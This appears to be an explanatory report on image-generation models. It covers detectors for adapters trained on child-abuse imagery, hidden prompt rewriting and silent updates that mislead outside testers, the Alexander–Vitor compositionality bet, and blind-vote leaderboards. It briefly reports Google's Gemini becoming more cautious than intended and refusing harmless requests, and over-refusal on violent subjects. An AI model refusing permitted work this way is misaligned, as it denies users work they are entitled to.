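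The researchers trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography for each of three base models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1 dev. They compared Gaussian probing with a simpler classifier that used only the adapter's weights. The simpler classifier did better with two of the three base models on datasets that neither method had seen in training. But it had partly learned to recognise particular datasets, which would help less with adapters made by strangers.

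It also relied on the size of an adapter's changes to the base model, which an uploader could easily hide. Among about 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai, the sexual ones tended to make larger changes. The researchers rescaled every adapter's changes to the same size and tested both classifiers again. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sexual adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect sorting.

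| Classifier | Original adapters | Rescaled adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

The team then tested Gaussian probing on real CSAM adapters through authorised organisations, which kept control of the material. The researchers neither trained such adapters nor handled abuse images. The method detected all 18 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1 dev.

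The WebWire press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* described the detector's results as 100 percent accuracy, but Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against expecting near-perfect detection in practice. The samples are small. If a detector misses a share $m$ of abusive adapters, its chance of catching 18 out of 18 is $(1-m)^{18}$, which is still 5% when $m$ is about 0.15. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 result is therefore consistent with a detector that misses about one in seven. The FLUX result is stronger, and by the same reasoning suggests a miss rate below about 4%, if its 74 adapters are typical.

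False alarms may be the harder problem. The method wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for the two older models, but 4.2% for FLUX. If a site received 10,000 FLUX adapters, 10 of them abusive, the method would flag those 10 and about 420 harmless ones, and moderators couldn't lawfully generate pictures to tell them apart. They could look at the descriptions and the uploader's history, or send flagged files to an authorised body. The method also flagged between 2% and 4% of adapters made for adult pornography, apparently in error, though Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of these may have been trained on abuse images.

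The method is designed to detect adapters trained directly on abuse images, but not merged models or pairs of adapters that look harmless separately and become dangerous together. Even so, a site that now relies on user reports could use it to check files before publishing them.

Africa and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a cheaper approach that doesn't run the model at all. An adapter adds a matrix $BA$ to one of the model's own. In the simplest case, its effect on an input $x$ is

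$$BA\,x = \gamma\,(a \cdot x)\,w$$

The list of numbers $a$ represents the cue that the adapter responds to, $w$ is what the adapter adds to the model's calculation when the cue appears, and $\gamma$ is the strength. Picking a new secret word changes $a$ and rescaling the adapter changes $\gamma$, but the direction of $w$ should stay much the same if the adapter still draws the same thing. The researchers used a standard calculation to recover that direction from $BA$ for each relevant layer, then joined the results and trained a simple classifier on them.

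The researchers tested the classifier on apparent age as a lawful substitute for CSAM. On 300 adapters trained on synthetic faces, it distinguished children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993. On a wider set of 957 adapters covering faces, birds, landscapes and other harmless subjects, it scored 0.976, about the same as Gaussian probing. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the score fell to 0.50, the level of chance, as expected if the classifier had been detecting real differences between the adapters.

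But the team did not test the method on an abusive adapter. An adapter that a parent trains on family photographs could set off an age detector, so a site would also need a test for sexual content, and nobody has shown that the two tests together would reliably recognise CSAM. However, any laboratory can lawfully repeat this experiment, while few can repeat the test that Suriyakumar and colleagues ran on real CSAM adapters. For security reasons, Suriyakumar and colleagues don't say how they obtained access.

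### Whether research concentrates on open models

If researchers mostly study the models that are easiest to get, published failures could make open models look worse than hosted ones. The technical studies by Creţu, Li, Leng, Han, Suriyakumar, Africa and their colleagues all relied on downloadable models. These studies aren't a fair sample, because several of them set out to study risks that only open weights create. A proper test would record the models used in a random sample of papers on image generators, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

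The closest study is a survey of research topics by Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They searched for papers on deepfake defences from 2020 to 2025 and narrowed 965 results to 39 highly cited ones. Of these, 34 never mentioned AI-made intimate images of real people, five mentioned them in passing, and none presented a defence designed for them. Most of this research aims to help viewers tell whether a picture is fake, which doesn't help a woman whose harassers already label it as fake.

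The survey shows that prominent research can neglect a very common form of abuse, but it doesn't identify which generators the papers tested. Its search terms, such as "detection" and "watermark", would also miss much of the work on making the generators themselves safer. Papers take time to collect citations, so the most cited ones tend to be older.

Research that explains or repairs failures probably relies mainly on open models, because most outsiders need the weights to do that work. Bias audits depend less on open models, since they can include hosted ones, as *Stable Bias* did. Press coverage may focus more on hosted models, because journalists can test ChatGPT or Grok with an ordinary account but can't see what people make with open models at home. OpenAI also publishes failure rates for its own hosted generators, which many developers of open models don't do.

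Publishing working code lets other researchers check a result, but it also makes the code available to abusers. Qiwei and colleagues cite an analysis of Mr. DeepFakes, a marketplace for sexual deepfakes, whose users shared links to software that drew on 43 academic papers.

Research on open models may favour older ones. Africa and colleagues ran their main tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Creţu and colleagues also took as their template. Only 4% of the 63,288 adapters in the survey were for that model, while 69% were for FLUX. Africa and colleagues report similar results on newer models, but a method doesn't always transfer easily. Suriyakumar and colleagues had to work out again which internal layers to read in SDXL and FLUX, and their false alarms were most common with FLUX.

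## How hidden processing and silent updates mislead outside testers

If a newspaper asks ChatGPT for 100 pictures of a chief executive and counts the women, the result depends on more than OpenAI's image model. A language model may have reworded the request, filters may have removed some of the pictures, and OpenAI may have changed the settings since last month. The newspaper has tested the whole system as it worked that day. This suits readers who want to know what ChatGPT's users see, but it misleads people who use the result to judge the model's weights or who quote it a year later.

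### Words the user didn't write

OpenAI announced on 18 July 2022 that DALL·E 2 would show a wider range of people, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* (2022). In its announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI wrote that it applied a new technique "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". It did not explain the technique. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure means little without a starting rate, since it could describe a rise from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%.

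Users soon worked out that DALL-E 2 was adding words to their prompts. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes how Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a person holding a sign but ended his prompt at "that says". He got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". If the system had added "black" to the end of his prompt, the model would have treated the word as the text of the sign. Two similar prompts produced a sign reading "FEMALE" and a caption reading "BLACK MALE". Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that coincidence was unlikely because generated pictures rarely contained coherent text unless the prompt did.

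A spokesperson then confirmed that the system added a race and gender to prompts about a generic person, "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI refused to give New Scientist access to run its own tests. Zhang's trick exposed the added words only when they landed in a part of the prompt that the model would draw as text. It couldn't show how often the system added words, or to which prompts.

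With DALL·E 3, OpenAI made prompt rewriting part of the published design. In ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 wrote the prompt that the image model received, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). It filled out vague requests, removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. People in pictures from an early trial had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to describe a wider range of people. Early versions of this tuning sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human features to nonhuman things.

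OpenAI also scored several versions of its prompt rewriting against its own standard of good behaviour. The scores are useful only for comparing the versions. The untuned version scored 60.8 and the released version scored 64.0. A second round of rewriting would have raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI left it out, partly because it would have made users wait longer. The diversity an auditor found in late 2023 therefore depended partly on how much delay OpenAI would accept.

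Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* explains that developers using its Azure cloud service could not switch off DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting, but received the rewritten prompt with each image, in a field called revised_prompt. In Microsoft's example, a six-word request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline grew to more than 80 words, with a sunset and a view of Mount Rainier added. The rewrite could differ each time, so a tester who sent the same request twice could not assume that the model had received the same prompt.

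### Google's suspension of people in Gemini

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke" after Gemini misrepresented the race of historical figures. A day after the halt, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the three-week-old feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. He said the tuning had failed to allow for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. The system had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and was refusing harmless requests.

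Raghavan was candid about the results, but his explanation of the mechanism was vague. "Tuning" could mean further training of Imagen 2, the image model that Gemini used, or instructions to a rewriter, or both. He did stress that the Gemini app was separate from Google's underlying models. The pictures were good evidence of how Gemini behaved that month, but little evidence of what Imagen 2 would have drawn from the user's own words.

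### What a bias audit measures

The newspaper's count of chief executives shows how rewriting can disguise a model. Suppose a rewriter adds "female" to a share $a$ of requests and leaves the rest alone. If the model always obeys that word, and otherwise draws a woman at rate $b$, the share of women in the pictures is

$$a + (1-a)\,b$$

With $a$ at 0.4 and $b$ at 0.1, the newspaper would find women in 46% of the pictures. It would get the same result from a model that drew women 46% of the time without a rewriter. ChatGPT's users would see no difference between the two, but a company that used the first model without the rewriter would get women in only 10% of its pictures.

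*Stable Bias* found that DALL·E 2 almost always drew white men for jobs such as CEO, yet OpenAI had given "CEO" as an example of a prompt that its diversity technique covered. The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion 2, which came out in November 2022, so they probably made their pictures after the July change. OpenAI may have weakened the technique by then, or may not have applied it to the access route they used, but the pictures alone can't show the reason.

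Researchers who have a generator's weights can remove the language processing and test it again. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight generators with 1,024 prompts, making 10,240 pictures with each. Four of the generators use a large language model to interpret the prompt, guided by standing instructions called a system prompt. These four followed prompts more closely than the other four, but their pictures showed a more skewed range of people. The two groups also differ in training data and size, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

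A better test compared the same models with and without their default system prompts. Park and colleagues found that removing the system prompts weakened the link between occupations and gender in the text embeddings, which are produced before the image. When they turned the embeddings back into words, the results often included a gender that the user had never mentioned. The people described matched those in the pictures 64% of the time. This match is moderate, since guessing would get some right, but it supports the idea that part of the bias comes from the text stage.

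Rewriting prompts can also reduce bias. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had language models reword prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The pictures became more varied although the generators stayed the same. However, elaborate prompts sometimes produced something the user hadn't wanted, and the method did poorly at representing disability. A language model's instructions evidently determine whether it adds or removes stereotypes, and the host of a closed system can change those instructions at any time.

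Auditors also disagree about what an unbiased result would be. Park and colleagues measured how far results were from an even split between groups, while Peinl measured unfair departures from population statistics. If half the firefighters in a set of pictures are women, the set is balanced by Park's standard but could be skewed by Peinl's, if the statistics used are for firefighters rather than the whole population.

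### When a refusal looks like inability

Suppose a tester sends 20 requests for a crowded courtroom scene. The system blocks 10 of them, and the model draws 8 of the other 10 correctly. The score depends on how the tester counts the blocks:

$$\frac{8}{20} = 40\%, \qquad \frac{8}{10} = 80\%$$

The lower figure is the chance that a user gets the picture, and the higher one is the model's success rate on requests that the system doesn't block. Newspapers and researchers can reasonably publish either, provided they say which. But the model's success rate on the full set may not be 80%, because the blocked requests may have been harder or easier than the rest. It could be anywhere from 40%, if the model would have failed all 10 blocked requests, to 90%, if it would have drawn them all correctly. The uncertainty is greatest for subjects such as violence, where over-refusal is common.

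Error messages can help show where a request was blocked. In *API Issue*, the API refused a developer's request that ChatGPT accepted. The error message gave the blocking stage as "output", so the model had drawn something, though not necessarily what the developer wanted. A block on the prompt would have given no evidence of the model's ability. The developer also reported that the API sometimes returns fewer pictures than requested, without explanation. A tester who counted only the pictures that arrived would miss those blocks.

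This is one user's report, and the replies were mixed. Another user had seen the same difference between the API and ChatGPT, while a third, who used only the API, had not had the problem. The report also doesn't prove that the API's filter was stricter, because ChatGPT may have reworded the request or quietly tried again.

Some refusals produce no error message for testers to count. Because DALL·E 3's prompt rewriter removed the names of public figures, someone who asked for a famous politician might get an anonymous man in a suit and conclude that the model couldn't draw likenesses. When the output filter flagged a picture as too sexual, the system also ran the prompt again without telling the user, steering the diffusion process away from whatever had triggered the filter.

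In 2022, people discussing DALL·E 2's weaknesses listed different kinds of limits together. *Scaling Image Generation Will Work* examined one such list, which included anime, realistic faces, legible text and complicated scenes. It called the first two limits "purely self-imposed" by OpenAI because other developers' models handled them well. It treated garbled text as a real fault, noting that the first DALL·E had spelled better. A later note records that anime had become routine by late 2023, which supports the essay's view that anime was not intrinsically hard.

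A "self-imposed" limit on anime could mean that OpenAI filtered out requests for it, in which case the weights might have been able to draw it all along. OpenAI could also have left anime out of the training data. The weights then couldn't have drawn it, but that wouldn't show what image generators in general could do. Policy can distort a test of ability even before anyone sends a prompt, as when a ban on human figures altered a public test of Imagen.

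### Updates under the same name

Microsoft's Bing Image Creator used DALL·E 3, but the version changed over time. On 18 December 2024, Microsoft announced an update called PR16 and promised that it would be twice as fast and produce higher-quality images, according to Digital Trends (2025). Users complained that their pictures had got worse. In its own tests, Microsoft had found the new version "a bit better on average". Microsoft and the users could both have been right, because average quality can rise while the results that particular people care about get worse.

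On 8 January, Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas, said the company would go back to the previous version, PR13. The rollback was slow, and according to Neowin's *Microsoft rolls back Bing Image Creator's DALL-E 3 upgrade after user backlash* (2025), it had by then reached all Pro users but only about a quarter of the requests that used "boosts", credits for faster service. Two people could type the same prompt into the same product on the same day and get pictures from different models. Microsoft disclosed this, but if it hadn't, testers could only have guessed from the pictures.

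OpenAI gives some API models dated names, such as gpt-image-2-2026-04-21, which let a tester request a particular version. A name such as chatgpt-image-latest is much less useful in a published study. But even a dated name doesn't identify the filters around the model. For instance, OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT after the BBC asked about Mindgard's violent pictures, so anyone who repeated Mindgard's test afterwards would have faced a different system.

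### Models that testers can no longer reach

DALL·E disappeared in stages, and its replacements have not lasted long. The dates in the table come from Microsoft, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its later revisions, and Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026).

| Model | Where people used it | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Microsoft Azure | 4 March 2026 |
| DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 | OpenAI's API | 12 May 2026 |
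| The official DALL·E tool | ChatGPT | 30 August 2026 |
| gpt-image-1 | OpenAI's API | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-image-1.5 and chatgpt-image-latest | OpenAI's API | 1 December 2026 |
| gpt-image-2 | OpenAI's API | 10 February 2027 |

Outsiders can no longer repeat the DALL·E 2 part of *Stable Bias*, or use Zhang's unfinished sentence to test how often the system added words. Anyone who kept the pictures can reanalyse them but can't make more. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A large customer might manage that, but a university group probably can't count on it.

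OpenAI has shortened the notice it gives before shutting down image models. In July 2026, it promised at least six months' notice for generally available models and had no separate rule for image generators. By November, it promised only three months for image generators, and it gave gpt-image-2 exactly three months. The April version of gpt-image-2 will have lasted less than ten months, so a study of it could easily still be in peer review when the model shuts down.

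### Repeating a test on an open model

An open-weight model can lose its official page too. In late August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it had published, from Hugging Face. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that people had downloaded the model more than 6 million times in the previous month. Its writers had been asking why Hugging Face still hosted a model trained on data that contained abuse images, and they thought their questions had probably led to the removal. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Runway called it a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. The timing favours the writers' explanation but doesn't prove it.

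The model remained on Civitai, and copies soon replaced it on Hugging Face. One community copy, listed on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, showed about 2.36 million downloads in late 2025. That is bad news for the people who wanted the model gone, because of the abuse it makes possible, and good news for anyone who needs to check an old experiment. (The official pages for Stable Diffusion 2, one of the models tested in *Stable Bias*, later disappeared as well, and users turned to unofficial copies.)

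A copy is useful for repeating a test only if it matches the original. The Hugging Face archive page *Stable Diffusion v1.5* points to a file it describes as "hash-identical" to Runway's. Changing even one weight would change the file's hash, so if the original researchers published the hash of their file, anyone can check a copy against it. The archive also points to a version converted to FP16, which stores each number less precisely. That version's pictures should look very similar, but small rounding differences can build up over dozens of steps and occasionally alter a detail.

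Identical weights can still produce different pictures if two programs use different samplers, guidance strengths or numbers of steps. If the generator first passes the prompt through a language model, different system prompts can also change the result. With some care, the tester can inspect all of these and hold them constant.

People who use an open model through a hosting company give up much of that control. According to a notice on DeepInfra's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page, the company replaced the model with SDXL Turbo because of low usage and now redirects requests for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the newer model. A researcher whose program kept running after the switch could publish results for the wrong model without seeing an error. Even before the switch, two runs could differ because DeepInfra used a random seed when the user left that setting empty.

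### What a test report should record

Hosts keep adding settings that a tester may not notice. For example, in November OpenAI added a planning setting called "complexity", which defaults to "high". Developers can also reach the same image model either with a single prompt or through a chat model, which may edit an earlier picture in the conversation instead of making a new one.

| What to record | Why |
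|---|---|
| The product, the route, and any chat model in between | ChatGPT and the API can treat the same request differently |
| The date, country and type of account | Hosts may update some users first or apply different rules by country |
| The dated model name, or the file's hash and number format | Names such as "DALL·E 3" cover several versions |
| The prompt sent, any rewritten prompt, and the system prompt if visible | The model may have received other words |
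| Every setting, including the seed and any defaults | Defaults change, and programs choose different ones |
| Pictures requested, delivered, and blocked at each stage | Readers can then calculate both success rates |
| Who or what judged the pictures, and by what standard | An even split and population statistics give different answers |
| The pictures themselves | Others can judge them again after the model has gone |

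Some of this information will be missing for a hosted model. According to OpenAI's *Images*, the API's revised_prompt field is optional, so an empty field doesn't prove that the model received the user's exact words. In such cases, a tester should write "unknown" and not describe the result as a property of the weights.

A tester can also check whether a hosted system changed during the study by resending the first 50 prompts at the end. A fall in the success rate from 80% to 60% would be about 2.2 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), just enough to suggest a real change. A fall to 70% could easily be chance, so catching smaller changes would require repeating several hundred prompts.

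## How release decisions shaped beliefs about what image models can do

Most people judge image generators by the pictures they happen to see, not by controlled tests, and in 2022 those pictures depended largely on how developers chose to provide access to their models. A bet made that June shows this effect unusually well, because the two sides wrote down in advance what would count as success, and people then argued about it in public for three years.

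### Five prompts and $100

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used DALL·E 2 to design a stained-glass window. He asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, and one result showed a creature that was half woman and half raven. The model could draw the elements he asked for but often attached them to the wrong things. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the relations that the words specify.

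Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of this within months. A commenter called Vitor replied that such failures showed the lack of an internal model of the world, and that fixing them looked "AI-complete", or about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. Alexander sets out the bet they made in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best image generator of the day five prompts:

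- a stained-glass picture of the woman, the raven and the key;
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat;
- a digital picture of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail;
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick;
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

Each prompt would get ten tries. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern, the pseudonymous writer behind gwern.net, would settle any disagreement. If the best generator was closed to both sides, they could persuade someone with access to run the prompts.

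DALL·E 2 got none of the five scenes right.

### Imagen and the robot farmer

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of the five prompts. Parti, another Google model that the public couldn't use, had succeeded on two, and Stable Diffusion on none. Stable Diffusion was the only one of the three that anyone could download, so a reader who tried the prompts at home would have seen none of the progress Alexander reported.

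Alexander spent most of those three months persuading someone at Google to run the prompts. Google had announced Imagen in May, so he reasoned that the model could probably already draw the scenes when he made the bet. If he was right, Google's staff could have answered the question on the day he and Vitor bet money on it.

Google hadn't released Parti's weights, so sceptical readers couldn't rerun the test with another hundred pictures. This matters because ten tries are a small sample. A model with a 15% chance of getting a scene right in each picture would still fail ten times in a row about 20% of the time. Parti got a third scene right on its eleventh picture, but the test counted only the first ten.

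Google's content policy also barred Imagen from drawing people, so Alexander replaced every human in the prompts with a robot. Keeping the weights private didn't require this ban, since OpenAI also kept its weights private but let users draw people. The substitution may have hurt Imagen, because a robot farmer has to look like both a robot and a farmer. It may also have helped, since Saharia and colleagues had found Imagen's pictures of people less realistic than its others. Google's filters also flagged a surprising number of the robot prompts, though Alexander doesn't say how many.

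Readers objected that the pictures weren't good enough. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had ten of his workers judge them. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split evenly over the llama, which had a globe-like object near its rump where the bell should have been. None thought the robot in the cathedral looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange instead of red. Surge judged that Imagen had succeeded on one scene out of five, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

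This part of the dispute was mostly about what counts as a bell on a tail, since everyone was looking at the same pictures. Access affected the judging only slightly, as when Surge wondered whether Alexander had sharper copies that would show lipstick on the fox.

Surge also asked people who hadn't seen the prompts to describe the pictures. None of them mentioned lipstick or said the bell was on the llama's tail. That test is too strict to decide the bet by itself, because people leave things out when they describe a picture. The cat prompt passed even though nobody who described its picture mentioned a factory.

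In the most useful comparison, Surge had 20 workers rate Imagen against DALL·E 2 on the same robot prompts without knowing which was which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL·E 2 on two. This suggested that Imagen, which Google had not released, was only somewhat better at these scenes than DALL·E 2, which OpenAI was already letting people use. Alexander's scores of three for Imagen and zero for DALL·E 2 had suggested that Google was withholding a large advance.

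### The later rounds

In December 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), on whether a model would win the bet to Chen's satisfaction during 2023. The community forecast was 90%, from 85 forecasters, but the question resolved as "No". Alexander gives a figure of 62% for prediction markets on the same outcome. Most forecasters expected a win by either figure, but they had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get.

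In January 2024, Surge AI tested DALL·E 3 and Midjourney on five prompts, with ten pictures per prompt and five judges. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed. DALL·E 3 drew the cat correctly nine times out of ten and the farmer twice, but never the llama, the raven or the astronaut. It came closest with the astronaut. One picture showed a fox in lipstick floating in front of the astronaut, and another showed the astronaut holding a fox with something red at its mouth that one viewer took for a cherry. Alexander would have won the bet if Surge had accepted either picture.

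Angry traders called Chen unfair, but by then the dispute was almost entirely about how to judge the images. Anyone could pay to use both models and rerun the prompts. Doing so would have been worthwhile, because a model that scores zero out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%. DALL·E 3 also normally worked from a rewritten version of the prompt, so the rewriting may have caused some of its failures.

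Alexander scored Google's Imagen 3 at three out of five in December 2024, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm the score. He waited, and on 1 June 2025 GPT-4o drew all five scenes, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

| Date | Model | Who could use it | Alexander's score | Surge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
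| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Invited users | 0 | – |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Google staff | 3 | 1 |
| September 2022 | Parti | Google staff | 2 | – |
| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Anyone | 0 | – |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | The public, as a hosted service | – | 2 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | The public, as a hosted service | – | 0 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | The public, as a hosted service | 3 | – |
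| June 2025 | GPT-4o | The public, as a hosted service | 5 | – |

### Marcus's objection

Alexander took the result as evidence that what people call real understanding is pattern-matching at a deeper level. He also wrote that he had bet on AI "mastering" compositionality. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that such systems lack compositionality, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that the models had mastered anything. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus reports that GPT-4o failed four times in a row when asked for five figures on a stage, in order, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels.

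Some of that is arithmetic. If a model gets each detail right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets a scene with $k$ details completely right with probability

$$q^k$$

With $q$ at 0.95, a scene with five details comes out right 77% of the time, and one with 12 details only 54%. A model can improve a lot and still often fail when someone makes the prompt longer. Alexander saw this with GPT-4o, which couldn't quite manage a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, although it had already drawn most of those things in simpler scenes.

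Length can't be the whole explanation, because at a 54% success rate per try, four straight failures would happen only about 4% of the time. Marcus's details were probably harder too, since nearly every dog in the training pictures has four legs. Marcus suggests that the five published prompts may also have become easier. They had been online for three years, and OpenAI could have trained on them or on pictures made to fix that kind of failure.

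Outsiders can't check how much GPT-4o relies on memorisation, because OpenAI hasn't published its training data. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, they could at least have searched the captions in LAION, its training dataset, for llamas with bells. Marcus's own tests provide some evidence against pure memorisation. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene with a scientist holding up a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it. The scene was new, although its structure was similar to the old ones.

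Alexander and Marcus disagree more about what will happen next than about the pictures. Alexander compares the failures to those of a person trying to hold too much in working memory, and expects them to go away once a model can plan a picture and check its work against the prompt. Marcus predicted that clear failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, which is still a year away. OpenAI has since moved in the direction Alexander expected. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) describes GPT Image 2 as planning where objects should go before it draws them.

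### What most people saw in 2022

Most people in 2022 knew the leading models only from pictures that somebody else had chosen. Suppose a model gets a difficult scene right one time in ten. A developer who makes 30 pictures has a 96% chance of getting at least one success to put on its website. The picture is genuine, but a visitor who expects every attempt to look like it will overestimate the model. Google's Imagen site let visitors choose only from a menu of fixed phrases, so they had no way to find out how often the model failed.

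Early users of DALL·E 2 were a more independent source. In *First impressions of DALL-E, generating images from text*, Willison (2022) described getting off the waiting list and being allowed 50 images a day, which he had usually used up by lunchtime. But these users posted the pictures they liked best, and OpenAI's rules limited what they could post. In the first months, the company asked them not to share photorealistic faces, so people who followed DALL·E 2 on social media might well have wrongly concluded that it couldn't draw a convincing face.

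A much weaker model, DALL-E mini, filled the gap. Boris Dayma, a machine-learning consultant, had built it to imitate the first DALL·E. With the original, he told Futurism's *Craiyon Dreams*, there was "no code, no model, you couldn't use it". Anyone could use Dayma's version, and it went viral in early June 2022. Its pictures were blurry and its faces were smeared, which was part of what made them funny.

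For a short time, DALL-E Mini, one consultant's imitation of OpenAI's DALL·E, produced images at a rate not far below DALL·E 2's. Hugging Face, which hosted DALL-E Mini, put its output at up to 50,000 images a day, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E Mini becomes Craiyon and hopefully the confusion stops now*. DeepLearning.AI's *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* gives about the same figure. OpenAI's invited users made over 3 million images in roughly the first six weeks of DALL·E 2, or some 70,000 a day.

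DALL-E mini's name led people to confuse it with OpenAI's DALL·E. Hyperallergic's *An AI Image Generator Is Going Viral, With Horrific Results* explained that the official DALL·E was still "under lock and key" and that DALL-E mini was unconnected to it. Dayma renamed his model Craiyon after OpenAI asked him to. The model had none of OpenAI's content rules, so it would try to depict celebrities and other subjects that DALL·E 2 refused.

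Someone who knew only DALL-E mini would have underestimated the technology, while the developers' showcases alone would have made it look more reliable than it was. It's harder to say how many people made either mistake, because the press coverage shows what people were looking at but doesn't measure what they believed.

The release of Stable Diffusion and the end of DALL·E 2's waitlist let more people try image generators whose output they had previously only seen. People still selected which pictures to share, but anyone who doubted that those pictures were typical could now generate their own.

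### Voting between two pictures

Comparison sites now give the public better evidence than showcases or viral posts. On Arena, formerly LMArena, a user types a prompt, gets pictures from two unnamed models and votes for one. Only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Artificial Analysis runs a similar blind vote.

Both sites turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that is closely related to chess's Elo system. If one model leads another by $D$ points, the share of votes it should win is

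$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A model with a 70-point lead wins about 60% of the time, and one with a 170-point lead wins about 73% of the time. According to Duke University, GPT Image 2 had a record lead of over 240 points on Arena in April 2026, which still means losing about one vote in five.

In late November 2026, Arena (2026) described the best open model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, as having 86% of the leader's score in its art category. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so this percentage is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would raise it to 92% without changing any expected votes. The gap was roughly 200 points, which means the leader would be expected to win about 76% of comparisons between the two models.

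Arena also tests models before release, under codenames. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a developer submit several versions of an unreleased model. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each version unless the developer withdraws it, and reports the result privately. A model appears in the public ranking only if it is available elsewhere or soon will be.

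The best-known codename is "nano-banana", which Google's team chose in July 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?* says users praised it for following complicated instructions and keeping a character's identity, and Google kept the name for later models. In 2022, Alexander needed months and a sympathetic insider to get five prompts into a secret Google model. Three years later, any Arena visitor could use one by chance, but could not choose it or find out who had made it.

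Critics have argued that private testing lets large companies enter many versions and publish only the best score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. The analysis covered the site's chatbot ranking. LMArena also isn't neutral, because it earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies. Still, 11 points would change the expected result by less than two percentage points. A developer who keeps choosing the version voters like may also end up with a model that suits voters better than it suits an architect or a textbook publisher, and new votes won't correct that.

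These rankings have partly replaced the showcase. In August 2026, Microsoft put the ranking in its headline, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (Microsoft AI, 2026). By the end of November, the model ranked seventh in Arena's art category.

### How far open models are behind

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* is the most useful source for comparing hosted and open models, because it marks which models have open weights and rates old and new ones on the same scale. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with 1,195 points, and Qwen-Image-2.1 was the best open model with 1,035. Under the leaderboard's rating formula, that gap means voters should prefer the hosted model about 72% of the time.

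The same list gives a rough history. The table shows the gap between the highest-rated hosted and open models released by each date.

| By the end of | Best hosted model listed | Best open model listed | Gap | Expected wins for hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | DALL·E 2 (542) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (548) | –6 | 49% |
| 2023 | Midjourney v6 (874) | SDXL (677) | 197 | 76% |
| August 2024 | FLUX.1 pro (890) | FLUX.1 dev (841) | 49 | 57% |
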